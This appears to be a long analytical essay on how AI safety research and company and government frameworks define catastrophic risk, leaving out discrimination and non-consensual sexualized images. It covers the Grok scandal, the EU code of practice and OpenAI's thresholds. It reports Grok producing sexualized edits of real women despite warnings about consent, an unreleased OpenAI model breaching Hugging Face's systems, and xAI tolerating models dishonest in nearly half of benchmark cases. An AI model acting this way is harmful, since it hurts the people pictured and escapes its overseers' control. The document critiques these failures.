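Silva and Oduro wanted to describe a field and also to test an argument by Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist. Wynter argues that modern Western thinkers treated one kind of person, the white, well-off, supposedly rational man, as the standard for all humanity. She calls this the overrepresentation of "Man". European thinkers defined him by contrast with Black and Indigenous people, whom they cast as less than human, and this helped justify slavery and colonialism.

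AI safety researchers often say they aim to protect humanity, so they have to decide what would be a catastrophe for humanity. Silva and Oduro argue that researchers have Wynter's Man in mind when they decide this. They say the field treats dangers that could reach him, such as an AI system escaping human control, as catastrophes, while treating harms that fall mainly on Black people as "bias", however serious they are. This explanation resembles the training account on a much longer timescale, because researchers would inherit their idea of the human long before they choose what to test.

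Silva and Oduro set out three expectations and what would count against each. They expected research on racial harm to remain absent from the conferences where safety research was growing, safety papers to rely on evidence from models instead of people, and researchers to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure had caused it.

All three expectations held. Of 254 papers in which race was a major topic, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 described the racial harm in safety terms. Even papers showing that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English presented that harm as an ethics problem.

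But a division of labor could produce the same results. Safety researchers may leave discrimination to colleagues who specialize in it, without holding any view about who counts as human. Some people also openly defend the priority as a deliberate choice. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told Rolling Stone in 2023 that machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings would be a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro object that any such ranking depends on who defines a catastrophe. It's a fair objection, but counting papers can't settle it. They also write that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is, but they didn't measure severity.

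Silva and Oduro were surprised that only 28 papers covered severe risks, and this low count is also a problem for their argument. If the field existed to protect Wynter's Man from catastrophe, it would probably study catastrophes more often, even allowing for the undercount.

### The definition of safety changes the answer

Part of Silva and Oduro's result follows from how they define safety. They class a paper as safety if its main subject is aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They class papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the papers treat bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper on racial stereotypes in a chatbot would therefore usually be excluded from their count of safety papers that mention race.

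They chose this definition because it matches the one in most companies' safety frameworks, and they acknowledge that it partly guarantees the finding that race research belongs to ethics. They therefore rely on how often safety papers mention race, where race research appears, and which vocabulary it uses. They describe all three measures as independent of the safety label, but the first is not, because it counts only papers that already have the label. The vocabulary is better evidence, because the language model judged each paper's wording separately from its class.

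*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) defines AI safety more broadly and finds a much broader field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to challenge the view that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", finishing on November 1, 2023, and sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing on blurry pictures. The smallest was undesirable behavior, which includes the papers on extinction. They conclude that AI safety continues the tradition of fields like aviation safety, and that people who doubt the extinction scenarios belong in the field.

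Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count a paper on making a car's camera recognize stop signs in heavy snow as safety research. Silva and Oduro would put it in a separate class, reliability, because the camera's software does one narrow job. The papers that make the field look broad in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review are therefore mostly absent from Silva and Oduro's. The reviews also differ in timing, since about 85% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers date from 2024 or 2025, after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had finished searching.

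The two reviews are closer on which people are studied. Discrimination is not one of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's eight risk types, although privacy comes up under two of them. They also excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one narrow use, which would probably rule out a study of how one county's judges respond to a risk score. Their review shows that safety researchers study many kinds of technical failure, but not that they study many kinds of affected people. In both reviews, papers on catastrophe are a small minority.

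To measure how much definitions matter, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which had classified many of the same papers. The labels matched for 81% of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27% of the 1,882 they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classed another 31% of those safety papers as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Since two careful teams can differ this much over what counts as AI safety, a figure such as 11.3% is only meaningful alongside the definition behind it.

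### Who writes papers with whom

Safety tests can also omit a harm because the people who write the tests never meet the people who study that harm. For example, someone designing a safety test for a medical chatbot may not know anyone who studies how such systems treat disabled patients.

Roytburg and Miller looked for this kind of separation in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They linked researchers who had written a paper together and kept only the 4,564 with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and conclude that the divide between safety and ethics is built into the structure of research.

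The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and by their own count 51% of these authors had matched keywords from both fields. With so many authors in both, the figure is plausible only if the calculation mostly left them out or treated them as a separate group. Either choice would make the two fields look further apart than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the safety and ethics fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence would exist in any network where a few prolific authors work with many people.

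The evidence on distance is mixed too. Roytburg and Miller checked which pairs of researchers they could connect within five steps from co-author to co-author. They could connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, so there is some separation. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

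Where researchers publish gives a hint of what they studied at college, which co-authorship doesn't reveal. In Silva and Oduro's data, about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, as did nearly all the safety papers. Many ethics researchers presumably had the same technical training as the safety researchers but studied discrimination or privacy. Technical training may influence researchers' methods more than their choice of subject, since most ethics papers also use automated metrics and few involve any people.

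## Company safety frameworks and the Grok image scandal

In Reuel and colleagues' audit, no launch report stated that the developer had decided against evaluating a social impact. Frontier safety frameworks are a better place to look for such decisions, because a company has to choose which risks to include when it writes one. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

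### Five criteria and three harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives explicit criteria for choosing risks. The second version, from April 2025, still seems to govern the company's tests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. But the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the framework's three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

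OpenAI tests new frontier models in each of its tracked categories before release. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a category, the company must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If the model reaches the next threshold, "Critical", safeguards are also required during development. These requirements don't cover harms outside the tracked categories, though OpenAI may address those harms under other policies.

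A risk must meet five criteria for OpenAI to track it:

- **Plausible.** Somebody can describe a chain of events by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
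- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The fixed date in the fourth criterion is sensible. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, every step might look small and no risk would ever count as new.

The table applies the criteria to three harms: a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, a model that rejects job applicants because of their race, and a model that makes sexualized images of real people without their consent. Several of the criteria mention severe harm, so every row except the one on severity ignores whether the harm is severe. The framework doesn't apply its criteria to the second and third harms, so those columns are one interpretation of its wording.

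| Criterion | Bioweapon | Hiring discrimination | Sexualized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, by testing help with each stage of making a weapon | Yes, by changing the name on identical résumés | Yes, by requesting edits to photos of consenting adults |
| Severe | Yes | Almost certainly not | Only if "grave injury" includes psychological harm |
| Net new | Yes, for a novice | Arguable: employers already discriminate, but not through one model used by thousands of firms | Arguable: fakes are old, but not free ones made in seconds |
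| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Partly: courts can award compensation if the applicant finds out | Yes: nobody can recall every copy |

The bioweapon meets every criterion, but hiring discrimination is not nearly severe enough. If a biased model cost a million applicants $5,000 each, the total would be $5 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the harm would have to be forty times larger to qualify.

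Sexualized images come close to meeting the criteria for inclusion. They are easier to test for than a bioweapon, and the damage is immediate and hard to undo. Their exclusion depends almost entirely on what counts as a "grave injury", which the footnote defining severe harm doesn't explain. Humiliating a million people would not qualify if the term means bodily injury, but harming a few thousand might if it includes lasting psychological harm.

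The criteria also exclude some severe harms. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It moved them to a second list, "research categories", for which it is developing better tests but hasn't set thresholds. This is written evidence for the measurement explanation.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework for a different reason. It used to track whether its models could change people's beliefs, but decided that this risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and to its investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others, including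 former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, criticized the update.

This comes closer to a deliberate priority than anything Reuel and colleagues found in launch reports. OpenAI wrote down general criteria, named a harm that didn't meet them, and described how it would handle that harm instead. But it published the criteria together with its decision to drop persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the criteria before making the decision. OpenAI also didn't explain why discrimination fell outside the framework, and it mentions bias only in passing, as something it studies elsewhere.

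The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and approves the description of each threat. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI lists academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government among those whose feedback it may use. It doesn't list anyone as a representative of affected people, such as job applicants or people whose photos are online.

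### What other companies track

Silva and Oduro note that companies' safety frameworks differ in name and structure but converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also note that most have no threshold for discrimination. A model could systematically disadvantage Black people applying for housing or jobs without triggering a safeguard under these policies.

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. The company describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that scope alone excludes most everyday harms. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, analyzed the major rewrite of February 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new risk reports as a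 gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Google DeepMind organizes its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model's abilities could enable severe harm. It attributes its choice of risks to "early research" into which areas were most likely to produce such harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no formal method behind that choice in its comparison of companies, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Meta does describe a method, in which it defines catastrophic outcomes, maps how they could come about, and then looks for scenarios that would be enough to cause them. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it wrote its own five criteria.

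xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had one of the shortest lists. xAI (2025) named two categories in August of that year, malicious use and loss of control. Its way of measuring the second drew some ridicule. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in just under half the cases on a benchmark called MASK.

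Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks name discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere may include these outcomes partly because of its customers, since a bank that buys a biased model could be sued.

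But naming a risk doesn't mean a company manages it well. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards.

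The median for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for risks they hadn't already thought of. This matters for omitted harms because a company can't give a reason for excluding something it never considered. The training account also predicts these low scores, although a company might equally avoid an open-ended search because it costs money and could turn up something expensive to fix. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

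### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Governments have started to build on these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear.

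The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

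These numbers are much lower than OpenAI's thresholds of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, but they still exclude everyday harms. The imaginary hiring model caused $5 billion in losses, five times California's figure. Those losses wouldn't qualify even at $500 billion, because lost wages aren't damage to property, the losses came from a million separate decisions, and rejecting applicants isn't on the list of conduct.

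OpenAI now has two frameworks with different standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a standard of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document also brought back a risk much like persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking thirteen months earlier. It includes "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, which is one of the risks in the EU's code of practice for these models. Nothing suggests that manipulation had become deadlier or easier to measure in that time, but the law had changed what the company needed to list, as the incentives explanation predicts.

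But the law has so far had less effect on testing. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but has no such tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release would often work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may sincerely think manipulation is hard to measure before release, since the effect of an influence operation depends on who runs it and who reads it, but monitoring is also cheaper.

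### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it set a high bar for including harms in its framework so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It doesn't claim that the harms it leaves out are unimportant. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people means 10,000 deaths on average, so a team with a few weeks to test a model could reasonably spend most of them on that risk.

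This argument justifies devoting more effort to pandemics, but not ignoring everything else. It also depends on how harm is measured. A system that counts only deaths and dollars gives no weight to harms to dignity, privacy or equal treatment, however many people suffer them. California's requirement of a single incident similarly leaves out harms that accumulate, such as a small bias repeated in millions of decisions.

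Another reason to prioritize severe risks is that the harm may be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues explain that older industries learned safety gradually, from accidents, and that this may not work for a harm that is global or permanent. Investigators can study a plane crash to make later planes safer, but an engineered pandemic might leave no chance to apply its lessons. By comparison, a company that discovers its hiring model is biased can withdraw it.

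Bias can be corrected after the fact if somebody is checking for it. But a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, so the bias could continue for years without producing anything that looks like an accident. A focus on irreversible harm is also a poor reason to leave out sexualized images, since the person pictured can't make strangers delete them. Learning from mistakes may be acceptable for society as a whole, but it is of little use to the people those mistakes harm.

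Supporters of a narrow scope also point to a division of labor. If a government agency already deals with discrimination while hardly anyone tests models for help with pathogens, an extra hour of work is probably worth more on pathogens. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), for example, states that it is narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. It focuses on "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that its narrower focus would complement a UN scientific panel with a wider remit.

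They named what they were leaving out and who would cover it, which is more than most companies do. The weakness of relying on other institutions is that they can't do everything the developer can. A scientific panel can assess evidence about bias, but it can't test an unreleased model or delay a launch. For some harms, no other institution's work can replace the developer's testing before release.

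The strongest argument for a short list, in my reading of the evidence, is practical.

A threshold that can halt a company's work has to be clear enough that its staff will act on it, and a long list of vague thresholds would probably lead them to ignore them all. OpenAI's thresholds seem to have had an effect. In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

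It's hard to know how much of this to credit to the threshold and how much to the breach, but the written threshold at least gave people something to invoke. The framework also tells OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some training of Astra continued under tighter security. By November the company was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyberattacks in the system card (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

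Everyday harms can have testable thresholds, however. A company could decide to delay an image editor if it undresses people in more than one in 10,000 attempts. That is more precise than OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Excluding harms because their thresholds are vague would also remove much of the current list. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable".

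Discrimination is also already illegal in many settings. In the United States, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race is breaking the law whether or not a model recommended it. A company might fairly ask why its framework should duplicate the work of courts and regulators. The usual answer is that these laws apply after the harm is done and rely on victims to notice and prove it, while the developer can run the résumé test in an afternoon. Existing law can also make the test easier to write by supplying the definition of the harm, as it does for NVIDIA's phrase "unlawful discrimination at scale."

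Finally, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it or for what. A model might screen résumés for a hospital in Ohio or a mine in Chile, under different laws and with different applicants. Anthis and colleagues support this point by arguing that nobody can guarantee fairness across all uses. But developers don't know who will try to build a weapon either, so they imagine a few likely attackers and test for those. They could do the same for a few likely employers. And a company that designs the product itself, puts it on its own social network and can watch what people do with it doesn't have the excuse of ignorance.

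A company could reserve its most drastic responses for catastrophes and still respond to other harms with smaller measures. It might stop the release of a model that helps make pathogens, but refer one that fails the résumé test to a committee, as under NVIDIA's policy, or release it without offering it for hiring. This would avoid most of the dilution that defenders of a short list worry about.

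### Grok and other people's photographs

Grok is built into X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. Users can mention Grok in a reply to somebody's post, and it answers in public. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit images other people had posted. Users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok often posted the result under the original photo, where the woman and her followers could see it.

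Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes on January 2, 2026 and counted 102 attempts to edit photos of people, mostly young women, to put them in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases. One of the women Reuters interviewed, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, had posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. When she objected to the edited versions, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

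Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok produced are in the millions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is less precise because it scales up from only about a hundred images in the sample. The group also didn't look at the requests, so its total includes images of invented people and photos that were already sexual. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. Neither figure counts victims, but if even one in a hundred of those 1.8 million images showed a different real woman, 18,000 women would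 have been depicted.

The company's first restriction, on January 9, allowed only paying subscribers to request images through replies. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the following days. On January 12, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its legal duties to protect users from illegal content. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14.

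The same day, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. On January 16, California's attorney general still sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the network, as EU law requires of large platforms.

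After the restrictions took effect, Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualized images based on photos of themselves and colleagues. In many cases they warned it that the person pictured had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of the first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

### Would a wider framework have prevented it?

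xAI (2025) dated a new version of its framework December 31, 2025, in the middle of the episode and one day before SB 53 took effect. It again covered malicious use and loss of control, and cited the California law. Undressing a stranger is malicious use in the ordinary sense of the words, and xAI stated that its categories were not limited to catastrophic risk as the law defines it. So the framework's wording didn't clearly exclude the harm, but it didn't name it either.

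Difficulty of measurement can't explain the gap. In a day, an evaluator could have taken photos of a few dozen consenting adults, asked Grok to undress them in the images, and counted how often it complied. Sexualized images of children are harder to test for, because producing them is a crime in many countries even as a test, but finding that the model readily undressed adults would already have been a clear warning.

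It also seems likely that someone at xAI had thought of the harm. The company's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. In August 2025 it had launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and The Verge reported that this produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Consumer groups then asked US regulators to investigate and warned of this kind of abuse. Because the harm had been in the news for months, the training account, which is about harms that never occur to evaluators, does not seem to explain this case.

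The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like xAI's, had no threshold for sexualized images, yet their models refused Reuters' requests. Those companies handled the harm through ordinary product rules and filters, outside their frameworks. The difference was therefore in xAI's conduct rather than the scope of its framework. The company released a feature that did what its own policy prohibited, and left it running for about two weeks while the results appeared in public.

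The incentives explanation fits the public evidence better than the others. On that evidence, xAI foresaw the harm and allowed it until the consequences for the company grew. Its first response was to restrict the feature to subscribers, which bad filters don't explain. It set stricter limits after two countries had blocked Grok and regulators had begun to act, although the model was the same and the staff presumably much the same. It is still possible that xAI simply built bad filters, and regulators with access to internal documents are better placed to judge what its managers intended.

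A wider framework might still have helped a little. If xAI had committed in writing to test for such images and to delay the feature if it produced them above a set rate, employees would have had a rule to cite, and California could have tried to fine the company for breaking it. But at $1 million per violation, the fine would be small for a company of xAI's size. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can only penalize them for breaking commitments they chose to make, so a company that expected to fail an image test would be safer leaving the test out of its framework.

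Existing laws on such images also had limits. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis rather than naked, and such images can fall outside these laws. Bengio and colleagues kept non-consensual intimate images in their narrower report, but found little systematic evidence of how common or severe the harm is.

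By the summer, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a failing grade. Its framework dated June 30 (xAI, 2026) is broader than the previous one. It follows the EU's code of practice, adds harmful manipulation, and states that severe harms may affect fundamental rights as well as health and security. xAI could interpret that wording to cover photos altered to undress people.

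## Two government decisions: the EU code and the UK institute

The EU code of practice that xAI's latest framework follows explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that signs and follows it complies with the parts of the law that the code covers. The early drafts required companies to assess large-scale discrimination. The final text, from July 2025, requires this only if the company decides that the risk qualifies as systemic. In Britain, a minister told the chair of a parliamentary committee in February 2025 that the government's AI testing institute would not focus on bias. In both cases, the people in charge argued that other laws or programs would deal with the harm.

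### Six risks, then five, then four

The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The first draft appeared in November 2024. According to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the draft named six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies".

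The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, cut the list to five by treating automated research as part of the loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination, which it described as "risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination." Its two examples were many organizations using one model for high-stakes decisions and a model passing its biases on to all the software built on it. The category excluded intentional misuse, so it wouldn't have covered an employer who told a model to reject women. Privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were on a secondary list, which companies had to consider when they looked for further risks.

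The third draft, published on March 11, 2025, added discrimination to the secondary list, which was now optional. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes that list, which includes "risk to non-discrimination" and risks to privacy and freedom of expression. Companies had to set risk tiers, including a level of risk they would not accept, only for the four risks that remained compulsory.

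| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory | Optional | Consider, then assess if it qualifies |
| Child abuse material and intimate images | Not among the six | Consider | Optional | Consider, then assess if it qualifies |

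Measurement problems are unlikely to explain this change. One consideration behind the second draft's list was whether developers could assess a risk, meaning that "assessment methods exist or can reasonably be developed". Others resembled OpenAI's criteria, such as how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it, but the draft set no minimum number of deaths. The drafters evidently thought discrimination belonged on the list in December, and developers could still test for it with résumés in March.

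Two weeks after the third draft, the lawmakers and the minister who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission in protest. They argued that ranking systemic risks in this way contradicted the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*). Campaign groups objected in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had also made protections against child sexual abuse material and intimate images voluntary.

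### How discrimination can get back on the list

The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, was a compromise. It sets out two ways a risk can come to require a full assessment.

One route is automatic. Every company that signs must assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** helping people to carry out attacks with such weapons, or causing accidents.
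- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalized targeting.

The other route depends on the company's judgment. The company compiles a list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a long set of examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

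A company must treat a risk that qualifies almost the same way as the four specified risks. It has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, though it has slightly more freedom in defining "acceptable". It can interview ordinary people or consult vulnerable groups to gather information, but the code lists these only as options, alongside web searches and expert panels.

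So a company can't simply ignore discrimination, which is an improvement on the third draft. But suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks identical résumés lower when the name suggests that the applicant is Black. The developer could accept that this might harm a great many people and still take the matter no further because older models do the same thing. Whether that reason is good depends on one word in the AI Act.

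### Does a systemic risk have to be new?

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The definition therefore covers a threat to fundamental rights only if the threat is "specific" to what advanced models can do.

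The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter consider this the core of the definition. In a statement released with the final text, they asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. Demanding rules are easier to justify for a few rich companies than for hundreds of smaller ones. That is a reason to limit which companies the rules cover, but the drafters could have done so and still kept discrimination on the list.

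A week after the third draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticized the narrow reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT argued that this reading adds a second condition. A model already has to be advanced enough for the rules to apply, and then each risk also has to come from whatever makes the model advanced. CDT points out that the Act treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and that the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

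A law's preamble can guide how courts read its articles but can't override them, so CDT's argument from the articles is more useful. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It would be odd, though not contradictory, to require a company to report such a breach without requiring it to look for the risk beforehand.

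Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read "specific":

- **A new category of harm.** Only a type of harm that older models can't cause would count. This would exclude discrimination, but it could exclude cyberattacks and weapons too, since older models already pose some risk of both.
- **A higher level of risk.** An old type of harm would count if advanced models made it significantly more likely or more severe.
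- **A capability that advanced models have.** The risk would only have to come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too. Discrimination would easily qualify.

Hacker and colleagues prefer something like the last of these, but concede that the middle one prevails. The code and the AI Office's guidelines both treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary ability to produce text or images, so discrimination qualifies only if it is significantly worse in the most advanced models.

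Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether bias grows with model size. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. They also argue that it affects the EU market, since biased hiring puts people in the wrong jobs and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital.

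A new model can discriminate at a lower rate than an old one and still harm more people because it is more widely used. Suppose an old model screens 100,000 Black applicants and wrongly rejects 4% of them because of their race, which is 4,000 people. Its successor wrongly rejects only 3% but screens two million, so it harms 60,000, fifteen times as many. A company that compared the rates would conclude that the risk was not specific to its new model, but it could conclude that the risk was specific if it compared the totals.

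Comparing totals seems more faithful to a law about systemic risk, which is meant to capture harm at scale, but it doesn't settle the matter. If employers chose the new model because it was more capable, the extra harm arguably comes from its capabilities, but that is much harder to argue if they chose it because it came free with their office software. Hacker and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable, but a company could decide from the same studies that discrimination doesn't qualify.

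Under the narrow reading, a harm can also drop off the list by becoming common. Hacker and colleagues note that image models well behind the frontier can already produce fake nudes of real people. As such tools become easier to find, the case that the risk is specific to advanced models gets weaker, even as more people become victims. OpenAI's rule that a risk must be "net new" works similarly, but it compares models with the tools available on a fixed date, while the EU's comparison moves forward with every new generation of models.

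### Leaving it to other laws

In a passage CDT quotes from the third draft, the drafters called the optional risks, including discrimination, serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules for AI systems, the data protection law (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act for dominant technology companies.

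Supporters of short company lists appeal to this division of labor, and it has a clear advantage in hiring. A small firm in Lyon that builds recruitment software on a large American model, for example, would know which jobs it is filling, who applies and what French law requires, while the model's developer would know none of this. If only one of them can test for discrimination, it should probably be the firm.

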